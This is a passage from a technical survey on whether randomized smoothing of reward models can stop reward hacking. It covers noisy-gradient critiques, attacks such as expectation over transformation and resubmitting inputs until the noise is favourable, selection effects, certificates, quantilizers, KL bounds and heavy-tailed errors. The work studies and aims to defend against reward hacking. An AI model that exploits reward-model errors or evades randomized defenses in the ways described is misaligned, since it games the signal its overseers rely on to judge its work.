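The formula assumes that the winning answer usually gets at least 70% of the votes. If two responses of similar quality split the votes 55 to 45, establishing which one leads takes about 1,000 draws, and even unlimited draws would certify a radius of only 0.13σ. The savings are therefore smallest for the comparisons that matter most late in training.

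Stopping the sampling early has the same limitation. With Voráček's confidence sequences, deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image could be certified took an average of 531 draws at radius 0.5 and about 2,100 at radius 2. The savings come from clear cases, which need few draws, but a policy whose responses are all similar produces mostly close ones.

Other methods avoid sampling at the time of use but give a weaker guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input, then subtract a safety margin measured on held-out examples. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. The method saves computation overall after about 100,000 queries, and a training run would easily exceed that number. But the guarantee requires the held-out examples to come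 from the same distribution as the later inputs, and training changes the policy's distribution at every step. The policy could also learn to exploit the second network's errors.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a test that takes little computation and approves an input if the model is confident enough on one noisy copy. They choose the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, the test approves no more than 5% whose prediction an attacker has changed. In a small experiment on classifying news articles by topic, the full certificate covered 84.7% of articles correctly against one inserted token, and the one-copy test covered 66.3%. Against four insertions, the figures were 38.2% and 10.3%.

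Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate can exceed 5% in rare classes, and that the attacker must not control which clean inputs arrive. Both conditions are a problem for reward models because a policy chooses the responses, and training makes it produce more of whatever scores well. If 1% of responses receive unjustified approval early in training, such responses can become a large share of the total as optimization continues.

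Lin and colleagues replace the noisy passes with a calculation that treats the network's features as linear near the input. Their method ran up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing on small devices and did not require training on noise. However, the approximation is least reliable where the score changes abruptly, as it does around a narrow exploit, and the method skips the noisy passes that would reveal the exploit.

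## Whether the protection comes only from noisy gradients

Certificates cover only small neighborhoods, so most of the evidence that smoothing resists an optimizer would have to come from experiments. Such experiments have misled researchers before. Many defenses that add randomness to a classifier appeared to stop attacks but had only made the attackers' gradients unreliable. The adversarial examples still existed, and better attacks found them. Smoothing a reward model might likewise only make the optimizer's gradients unreliable.

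### Gradient obfuscation

A typical attack on an image classifier computes how each pixel affects the classifier's loss, changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that leave such attacks without a useful gradient. They found three causes: non-differentiable steps, which make the gradient missing or wrong; randomness, which makes it vary between runs; and very long computations, which make it vanish or explode.

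They tested nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine learning conference against attackers who know everything about the model except its random draws. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They also list five warning signs:

- A single large step fools the model more often than many small ones.
- Attacks that don't use the gradient do better than attacks that do.
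- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the attack's success rate.

One of the broken defenses randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they thought it computationally impossible to attack all the random variations at once. But an attacker needs only a sample of them, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

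∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation and E is the average over t. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, averages their gradients and uses the result to update the image. This method, called expectation over transformation, reduced the accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Adding Gaussian noise is also a random transformation, so the same method estimates the gradient of a smoothed reward.

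### Later tests of random defenses

Attackers often don't need to average gradients over several random draws at each step. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated attacks on five random defenses with only one draw per step. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, these attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, because noise in the gradient largely cancels over many steps.

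Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 made the gradients noisy enough that averaging them helped the attack. With a budget of 1,000 gradient computations, an attack that took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each. A test that omits the averaging would therefore overstate the robustness of a smoothed model, though not by much in this case.

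Some of the robustness also disappeared after the classifier was fine-tuned on noisy images. Before fine-tuning, a classifier smoothed with heavy noise was almost impossible to push toward a chosen wrong label. Afterward, it was more accurate but much easier to attack. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent robustness came from errors that the noise itself caused. A reward model whose scores are very inaccurate under noise could look safe for a similar reason, since a policy that learns little from the scores also learns few ways to exploit them.

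*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of randomness from that of averaging by reusing the same noise for every prediction. When each prediction averaged over about five or more noisy copies of the input, Gaussian smoothing with fixed noise resisted attacks as well as the random version. The protection therefore came from averaging over nearby inputs rather than from unpredictability.

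Randomness still complicates evaluations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later tests showed earlier gains from diffusion-based defenses were overestimated, and that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when measuring robustness. Evaluations can also underestimate robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) rescored saved adversarial images from an earlier attack and found the defense substantially more robust than the attack had suggested. One likely reason is that some of those images had fooled the defense only by chance.

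The 2018 warning signs are still used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that its defended classifier kept 81.8% accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 76.6% under a suite of attacks that averages over the defense's randomness. Lower accuracy under the gradient-free attack would have suggested that the gradients were misleading.

### Certified and observed robustness

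A correct certificate does not depend on bad gradients, because its proof covers every change within the radius, whether or not an attack could find it. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues left defenses with proofs out of their case study. A certificate can still be wrong because of a programming error or, with probability α, an unlucky sample.

The certificate guarantees nothing beyond the certified radius, so robustness observed there could come only from noisy gradients. Suppose a preference has a certified radius of 1.16 and an attack fails to reverse it with a change of length 2. The smoothed model may really be stable at that distance, since the certificate assumes the worst base model consistent with the votes, or the attack may have averaged too few gradients. The same doubt applies within the radius to any stability beyond the guaranteed minimum. For example, attacks on Chiang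 and colleagues' smoothed object detector did far less damage than its certificate allowed, but the certificate does not show how much of that difference came from real robustness and how much from weak attacks.

### Why the critique changes for a policy

Policy-gradient training uses the reward model's scores but not its gradient, so obscuring that gradient alone gives no protection. If smoothing protects against a policy trained this way, it must either change the reward being maximized or make the policy's own gradient less reliable by adding noise to the scores.

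The second effect does not last. Let s(y) be the smoothed reward of response y. The gradient of the policy's average smoothed reward is

E[ s(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is now the average over the policy's responses to prompt x. Replace s(y) with R, the score of a single noisy copy of y. For any given response, R averages to s(y), and ∇ log π(y | x) does not depend on the noise. Averaging first over the noise and then over the responses gives

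E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[ s(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

One noisy score per response is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient. Subtracting the group's mean score, on average, only rescales the gradient by a factor that depends on the group size.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for rewards with added zero-mean noise that is independent of the response. Smoothing noise depends on the response, because scores vary more near a narrow peak, but the derivation above requires only that the noisy scores of each response average to its smoothed reward.

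What the noise adds is variance. With K responses and m noisy copies of each, and without subtracting a mean, the variance of the estimated gradient is

(1/K) · ( S + N/m )

S is the variance that would remain even with exact smoothed rewards, because the policy samples only some of its possible responses. N is the extra variance from scoring a single noisy copy. More draws per response reduce only N, whereas more responses reduce both parts. If S = 4 and N = 1, one response with one draw gives a variance of 5. Four draws lower it to 4.25, and even unlimited draws leave it at 4. Four responses with one draw each give 1.25.

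The best number of draws depends on what a response costs to generate. If generating one costs a and scoring a noisy copy costs b, a fixed budget yields the lowest variance at

m = √( (a/b) · (N/S) )

With the same S and N, and generation 16 times as expensive as scoring, the best choice is two draws.

Noise can thus slow a policy by forcing it to take smaller steps or sample more responses, but with enough training the policy still optimizes the smoothed reward, including the broad errors that survive smoothing. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Any lasting protection has to come from the difference between the smoothed reward and the base reward.

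### Slower learning or a worse result

Experiments on reasoning tasks show how much noise policy training can tolerate, although they corrupt the rewards directly rather than smoothing a reward model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored, late in training, 0.890 without noise, 0.870 with a noise rate of 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50%, the score fell to 0.355 and varied widely between runs.

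*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern with a model of training in which a checker accepts or rejects each answer. The outcome depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If this difference is positive, the policy eventually learns to give only correct answers, and noise affects only how long that takes. If it is negative, training makes the policy worse. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning changed at zero, as the model predicted.

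This model leaves out the KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) includes one and proves that random errors by the checker then make the final success rate strictly lower. The errors shrink the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers, while the penalty for moving away from the reference policy stays the same.

Suppose a policy starts out answering 20% of questions correctly, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and β = 0.5. The best policy under the penalty is right 65% of the time. If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.6, and the best policy is right only 45% of the time. Lowering β to 0.3 restores the 65%.

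Smoothing also often compresses differences between scores, so a policy trained on a smoothed reward may hack less simply because the KL penalty holds it closer to its starting point. In that case, neither noisy gradients nor the removal of errors would explain the reduction in hacking.

### When selection favors lucky draws

The derivation above requires the update to be linear in the scores. Best-of-n selection is not linear, because it keeps only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a sound answer scores 0.75 in every noisy copy, while twenty poor answers each lie near a narrow error and score 1 in a tenth of their noisy copies and 0.4 in the rest. The poor answers have a smoothed reward of 0.46, so exact smoothing would always select the sound answer. But with one draw per answer, a poor answer scores 1 and wins in 88% of selections. Averaging ten draws per answer reduces the poor answers'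 win rate to 0.3%.

Generating more responses makes the problem worse. If 1,000 responses have the same smoothed reward and their noisy scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest noisy score will exceed the smoothed reward by 3.2 points on average. Averaging 100 draws per response reduces the excess to 0.32 points. Rescoring only the leading responses with fresh noise is a remedy that takes less compute. Scoring the same response repeatedly causes a similar problem. Lucas and colleagues show that attackers succeed more often when they resubmit an input until the noise is favorable.

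Many group-relative methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. This step is nonlinear because the noise affects the divisor too. Suppose a group has two responses, A and B. A always scores 0.7, while B scores 0.8 in 60% of draws and 0.2 in the rest, for an average of 0.56. Subtracting the mean alone would favor A on average. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher scorer an advantage of +1 and the lower scorer −1, whatever the gap. B scores higher 60% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.2 and training reinforces the response with the lower smoothed reward. Averaging two draws of B fixes this example, because B then scores higher only 36% of the time.

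In larger groups, a single draw has less influence on the standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much weight each prompt gets. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the smoothed rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the noise shrinks the normalized advantages by about 11%. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the responses are closer in quality, it shrinks them by about 80%. The noise therefore reduces the weight most for prompts on which the policy's responses are hardest to tell apart.

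Reusing the same noise for every score would make selection repeatable, but the average over a few fixed draws is a deterministic reward with its own errors, which a policy could learn to exploit. Drawing fresh noise for each score prevents this because a response's lucky draw doesn't carry over to the next step.

### Training through the reward model's gradient

The original critique applies directly to image generators trained by passing the reward model's gradient back through the image, as in Kim and Sim's experiments. If a defense makes that gradient useless, it may appear to prevent reward hacking when the generator has only failed to optimize the reward.

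The gradient noise from Gaussian smoothing alone would not obstruct optimization for long. If the reward model is differentiable, the gradient at one noisy copy of an image is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed reward's gradient, and the errors cancel over many steps. The greater danger comes from components added to help the reward model tolerate noise, such as a denoiser that runs for many steps or rounds its output. Athalye and colleagues defeated such components by running them normally but using a smooth approximation of them to compute the gradient.

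Researchers could test a smoothed image reward with an optimizer that uses only scores, such as best-of-n or a policy gradient. If this optimizer reaches a higher smoothed reward than training through the reward's gradient does, and its images score worse on a held-out measure of quality, the apparent protection came from bad gradients.

### Smoothing can help the optimizer

Smoothing can also make a reward easier to optimize. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright, 2012) uses it to speed up the minimization of convex functions, whose local minima are all global but which may have sharp corners where the gradient jumps. Averaging over random changes to the input rounds off the corners, which allows faster methods. With m gradient samples at each of T steps, the main part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Tm).

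The algorithm gradually reduces the noise until it is solving the original problem. A defense has to keep the noise, since otherwise the narrow errors return. The convergence proof does not cover language models, whose training objectives are not convex, but smoothing can make a peak easier to find in other settings too. In the earlier example, smoothing with σ = 0.2 lowers an error of height 10 and width 0.1 to a height of 2 in two dimensions. At a distance of 0.5 from its center, the error adds only 0.00004 to the base reward but 0.16 to the smoothed reward, so smoothing makes it much easier for a search to find from there, even though it is worth less.

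*Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (Kim, Ki et al., 2026) uses Gaussian smoothing to train simulated robots through the gradient of a learned value function, which predicts future reward. Its formula averages the exponentials of the noisy values, then takes the logarithm, which gives high values much more weight. If 99 noisy copies are valued at 0 and one at 10, the ordinary average is 0.1, but this formula gives 5.4 at a temperature of 1. The method performed well on locomotion tasks, but its formula would preserve much of a narrow error that an ordinary average would almost remove.

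### Noise added to the score

Noise can also enter after the reward model has scored the response. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number with a mean of zero to each final reward. This leaves every response's expected reward unchanged, so an overrated response stays just as overrated. Noise on the input can remove a narrow error because it does change the expected reward.

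ReDit is meant to speed up training when rewards take only a few values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the same length of training, it raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.8% on grade-school math problems and from 48.0% to 52.6% on the harder MATH dataset. It had no discernible effect when the rewards were continuous scores from a reward model.

Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but their proof omits a step used in their main experiments, dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are normally zero. With this division, even tiny noise produces advantages of ordinary size and random sign. The policy then takes random steps on prompts from which it would otherwise have learned nothing.

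ReDit would make a useful control in an experiment on smoothed reward models. Researchers could train one policy on scores of single noisy copies of each response, a second on scores averaged over many copies, and a third, the ReDit control, on the base reward plus random noise with the same variance as the single-copy scores. They should not divide advantages by their standard deviation, and they should compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. If the first and third policies hack less than one trained on the plain base reward but the second does not, the benefit came from noisy updates. If the first and second hack less but the third does not, the benefit came from the change in the reward.

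## What a guarantee against a policy would have to say

An experiment can show that smoothing reduced hacking in one training run, but a guarantee would have to cover every policy that training might produce. The certificates of randomized smoothing don't do this, because researchers developed them for an opponent with much less freedom than a policy has.

### A fixed attacker and a policy

Someone who attacks an image classifier starts from a given photograph, may change it only by a limited amount, and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. A certificate for that photograph guarantees that no change within a certain radius alters the answer. If the classifier labels the original correctly, every altered copy within that radius also gets the correct label, provided that the change does not alter what the picture shows.

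A policy in training does not have to stay near a given input. It writes whole responses, which may resemble nothing a person has judged. Training rewards the policy for high scores rather than for changing a score, so an exploit can have a perfectly stable score. The policy also learns from perhaps a million scores, whereas a certificate covers the neighborhood of one response.

A guarantee against a policy has to concern averages over its responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts a strict definition from earlier work, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy. To rule this out, a theorem has to give a lower bound on the policy's average true reward.

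A guarantee needs more than the size of the gap between proxy and true reward or the shape of the true-reward curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same large amount still ranks responses perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n selection, but their theorem also allows it to decline from the start.

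### How far the average score can rise

The Lipschitz constant of a smoothed reward limits how much the score can differ between two responses. Extending this limit to two policies requires a distance between their response distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance W. A pairing matches the reference policy's responses with the trained policy's so that all the probability of both is used, and W is the smallest average distance within pairs that any pairing achieves. If training leaves 90% of the reference policy's responses unchanged and moves the other 10% by a distance of 5, W is at most 0.5.

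Within each pair, the smoothed scores differ by at most L times the distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the best pairing gives

average smoothed reward of the trained policy − that of the reference ≤ L · W

For scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, L is about 0.80, so a policy that has moved by W = 0.5 can have gained at most 0.40.

This limits the gain in proxy reward but not the loss of true quality, which could fall to zero while the smoothed reward rises by 0.40 or stays the same. The limit also applies to real improvement, since a policy whose answers improved by 0.6 could gain no more than 0.40 in smoothed reward.

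Limiting how much true reward can be lost requires an assumption about the true reward. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L*, its average can fall by at most L* · W. This bound holds for any reward model, smoothed or not, so smoothing contributes nothing to it.

#### Certificates under distribution shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, come closer to what is needed, because they certify accuracy instead of stability. Their model adds noise to each input before answering. If the distribution of inputs moves by a Wasserstein distance of ε, the model's average accuracy changes by at most

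2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

for Gaussian noise. The formula gives the largest possible difference between the noise clouds around two inputs a distance ε apart, and the chance of a correct answer cannot differ by more than the clouds do. In a real shift, some inputs move further than others. The curve flattens as the distance grows, so the average of its values over all the inputs is at most its value at the average distance.

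The method needs only one noisy copy per input, and certifying a whole distribution takes about as many samples as certifying a single image in the usual way. Kumar and colleagues used it to certify image classifiers against shifts in color, brightness and saturation.

For a reward model, accuracy could be the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. If that share is 70% on the original distribution, an average movement of half the noise level lowers the guarantee to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

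A more basic problem is that the proof assumes an input's correct label stays the same when the input changes. This is reasonable when a photograph gets darker, but training a policy is meant to change the quality of its responses, so the correct scores and rankings change too.

The Wasserstein distance is also hard to measure. A developer can get an upper bound by pairing random responses from the two policies to the same prompts, but the bound is loose. It would be positive even for two identical policies, whose distance is zero.

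### How far errors can grow away from the data

A bound on the reward model's error has to start from responses whose true quality is known. Suppose the smoothed reward is within η of the true reward on every response in the training data. Now take a new response y at distance ρ from the nearest training response x. Moving from x to y changes the smoothed reward by at most Lρ and the true reward by at most L*ρ. In the worst case these changes go in opposite directions and add to the original error, so the error at y is at most

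η + (L + L*)ρ

On a scale from 0 to 1, with η = 0.05, L = 0.8 and L* = 0.2, the limit on the error is 0.05 + ρ. At a distance of ρ = 0.45, the limit is 0.5, so a response that deserves 0.3 could score 0.8.

Unlike the Wasserstein bound, this one limits the damage from hacking no matter how many candidates the policy searches, because it covers all of them at once. If every candidate lies within 0.05 of the data, no error exceeds 0.10, and the highest-scoring candidate is at most 0.20 worse than the best one.

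Without smoothing, L would be the constant of the neural network itself, which Kumar and colleagues note becomes extremely large for deep networks. But adding more noise can make the bound worse. Doubling σ halves L to 0.4 and lowers the slope of the bound from 1.0 to 0.6. If the extra noise also raises η from 0.05 to more than 0.23, the bound at a distance of 0.45 gets worse.

Each of the other quantities is hard to determine. L* is a claim about the true reward, and it fails when distance is measured by the number of words changed, since changing one word can reverse a piece of advice. η limits the largest error on the training data, so a low average error is not enough. Labelers supply comparisons rather than true scores, and they often disagree.

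The greatest difficulty is keeping ρ small. Suppose responses fill a cube with sides of length 1, and every point of the cube must be within 0.45 of a labeled response. This requires at least 1,150 labeled responses in 10 dimensions and more than 330 million in 20, because the balls of radius 0.45 around them must together have at least the volume of the cube. Coverage is therefore feasible only if the responses vary in few directions that matter, or if the policy stays close to the data.

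A developer could encourage the policy to stay close by training it on the lower limit itself:

s(y) − η − (L + L*)ρ(y)

where s(y) is the smoothed reward and ρ(y) the distance from y to the nearest labeled response. If the assumptions hold, this score never exceeds the true reward, so a policy that averages 0.6 on it deserves at least 0.6. Fresh labels on the policy's responses, as in iterated RLHF, would reduce ρ where it matters most.

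### Limiting probabilities instead of distances

Another family of guarantees limits how much more likely a policy can make any response than it is under a base distribution, so these guarantees don't require a way to measure distance between texts. The simplest example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to choosing the highest-scoring action. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top tenth.

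The quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The average hidden cost therefore rises at most tenfold, whatever the cost is and however badly the score measures it. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice in one response in 10,000, the quantilizer gives it in at most one in 1,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's further result that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost.

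A developer could draw 100 responses from a language model and return a random one of the ten with the highest scores. This makes no response more than ten times as likely as it was under the original model. For best-of-n, the limit is n. A trained policy can also have a limit. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely. That is a factor of 7.4 for β = 0.5, but about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

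The form of the penalty matters. A system that returns the single response with the best combination of score and log-probability puts all its probability on that response, even though the system may look similarly cautious. *When to use quantilization* explains that the hidden harm of that one response could be unlimited.

The guarantee also requires that hidden effects can only be harmful. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, but the top tenth of responses by score could all be harmful. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

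Repeated choices weaken the limit as well. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten choices separately could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent. For a single answer, the developer can avoid the problem by selecting among whole responses.

The quantilizer's guarantee is the same for any score, so smoothing doesn't strengthen it. Smoothing could still improve the outcome by moving narrow exploits out of the top tenth.

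#### A floor under the true reward

Quantilizers limit harm but do not promise improvement. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that can do so, using the correlation between proxy and true reward. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's responses, and let c be their correlation there. If a trained policy has an average proxy reward of m, its average true reward is at least

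c·m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² measures how unevenly training has changed the probabilities of responses. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. For a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q, χ² equals 1/q − 1.

The table applies the bound to quantilizers whose proxy scores follow a normal distribution. The last two columns give the guaranteed change in true reward, in standard deviations.

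| Selection | Average proxy reward | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 | +0.52 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −3.6 | −1.8 |

Mild selection is certain to help at either correlation, but strong selection could do serious harm at both. The worst case assumes that the proxy's errors occur where they do the most harm, so actual results would usually be better. Liu and colleagues train policies against that worst case. Across five simulated environments, these policies had higher worst-case returns than policies from an earlier method.

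Smoothing can improve this guarantee only by raising the correlation. An exploit that the reference policy almost never produces has little effect on the correlation, so removing it barely changes the bound, even if it is the one a policy would eventually find. If smoothing also blurs real differences, the correlation falls and the guarantee weakens.

The correlation gives no information about responses that the reference policy never produces. Wahi notes that a language model gives almost every text some probability. That probability is often so small, however, that a policy which regularly produces the text has an enormous χ².

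#### Bounds based on KL divergence

Developers more often track KL divergence, which a policy's own samples are enough to estimate. Wahi gives a bound for it. If the reward model's errors span a range of M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most

M · √(KL/2)

With both rewards between 0 and 1, errors range from −1 to 1, so M is 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most 0.2. At 2 nats, the limit equals M, so it rules out no possible change. Best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20 by the conventional formula, and policies trained by reinforcement learning often move much further.

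Wahi also warns against treating such limits as predictions. A policy can move only slightly and still concentrate probability on an exploit near its starting point, or it may move far and reach responses that the reward model scores accurately. Smoothing would tighten the bound if it reduced M, but one broad error is enough to keep M large.

### Errors with heavy tails

If errors are unbounded, M is infinite and the KL bound no longer limits what a policy can gain. The possible gain then depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, some policies have an arbitrarily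 high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, these policies may be no better than the reference policy.

Suppose the reward model's error on a response from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy could match the reference policy except that one response in 1,000 has an error above 1,000. This would add about 1.5 points to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.013 nats. If instead one response in 10,000 had an error above one million, the policy would gain about 150 points with a divergence of 0.003 nats. The KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the policy can gain more reward with less divergence by producing larger errors less often.

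If errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by m points requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so a gain of 1.5 points requires at least about 1.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

The same contrast holds for a policy that picks at random among responses above a score threshold, much as a quantilizer does. Under slightly stronger conditions, independent heavy-tailed error makes the average utility of the selected responses fall back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's limit on expected harm still holds, but the benefit of selection disappears.

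#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but also consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have moved by 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 points.

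These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart does not occur in ordinary RLHF, though a better search might find larger scores. Policies in the gold-model experiments still hacked their rewards, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and utility. In their example, utility follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The errors average zero at every level of utility. But if they vary widely enough, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses that the reward model overrates. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings the average utility back to zero.

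#### Whether smoothing thins the tail

Averaging makes large errors rarer if they are narrow, but it does not make a heavy tail light. Suppose the average combines 100 neighbors with independent errors, each of which exceeds t with probability 1/t³. For large t, the average error exceeds t almost only when one of the 100 errors exceeds 100t, which happens with probability about 1/(10,000t³). The tail is 10,000 times thinner but still heavy, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues still applies.

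The median does much better. The median error of 101 neighbors exceeds t only if at least 51 of the errors do, so its tail falls as 1/t¹⁵³. This tail is still formally heavy, but errors large enough to matter would hardly ever occur. If all the neighbors share the same error, neither method thins the tail.

Bounding the score removes the tail completely, as Kwa and colleagues point out. Certificates for averaged scores already require a bounded score, so the bound, not the smoothing, protects any reward with such a certificate from catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding also discards information when extreme values are real. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were beyond the clipping limit.

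### Certificates over a million queries

Each certificate has a small chance of being false, so false certificates can add up when a policy makes many queries. With a failure probability of α = 0.001, up to 1,000 certificates in a million could be false on average.

False certificates may also be more common among the top-scoring responses, which training reinforces most strongly. Suppose 1,000 responses correctly receive a certified score above 0.9, and 500 others receive one only because of unlucky sampling. A third of the certificates above 0.9 are then false. Certifying these responses again with new noise would remove nearly all of the 500.

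The developer can instead split a total failure probability of 0.001 among all million certificates. With 1,000 draws per certificate, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 2.46σ to 2.04σ.

The calculation remains valid even if each response depends on all the earlier scores, as long as the developer draws new noise after the policy produces each response, so that the response cannot depend on that noise. A policy can learn to exploit reused noise, and the probability of a false certificate could then rise well above α.

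Adaptive queries are therefore a manageable problem, although even a valid certificate doesn't show that a score is right.

### Certificates for agents under attack

Researchers have also studied adaptive attackers in reinforcement learning, where smoothing comes with guarantees about total reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) studies an agent that plays a game while an attacker alters what it observes. The attacker can spread the changes over the steps as it likes, but the square root of the sum of their squared lengths may not exceed a budget B. The agent defends itself by adding Gaussian noise to every observation before it acts.

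The standard certificate does not cover an attacker who adapts to the agent's actions. In a game with two steps, the agent's first action may reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use that information to choose how to change the second observation. The proof for classifiers requires the noisy input to follow the original Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount, but here the second shift can depend on the noise in the first observation.

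Kumar and colleagues solve this with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, since for any random strategy some deterministic one does at least as much damage. They then show that the worst case for any adaptive attacker is no worse than that of a very simple one, who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. For the simple attacker, the noisy observations do follow a shifted Gaussian. If the agent reaches a certain total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it therefore still reaches it under attack with probability at least

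Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the same formula as for a classifier, so adapting during the game gives the attacker no extra power in the worst case. With p = 0.95 and a budget equal to σ, the agent still succeeds at least 74% of the time. In tests on a simplified version of Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under practical attacks.

#### Later work

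*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, certifies the average total reward directly by solving a convex optimization problem. Its bounds are tighter and also cover attacks that change some of the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues train agents specifically for a larger certified radius, which raised the certified reward to as much as twice that of earlier training methods. They note that without such training, the certified reward falls rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grows.

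*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the approach to objectives that penalize variable outcomes. Training agents to be more risk-averse raised the certified reward at first, but too much risk aversion made them overly conservative and lowered it.

A certificate covers only the smoothed agent, just as a certificate for a reward covers only the smoothed reward. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing lowered the agents' success rate in the absence of attacks to about 65%. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed agents and used the certificates only to check how smooth the trained policies were.

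#### Why the guarantee does not carry over

All these theorems protect an agent against an attacker who corrupts its observations, and they assume that the reward is correct. In reward hacking, the agent is in the attacker's position, the reward model is the target, and there is no limit on how far the agent can shift the reward model's inputs.

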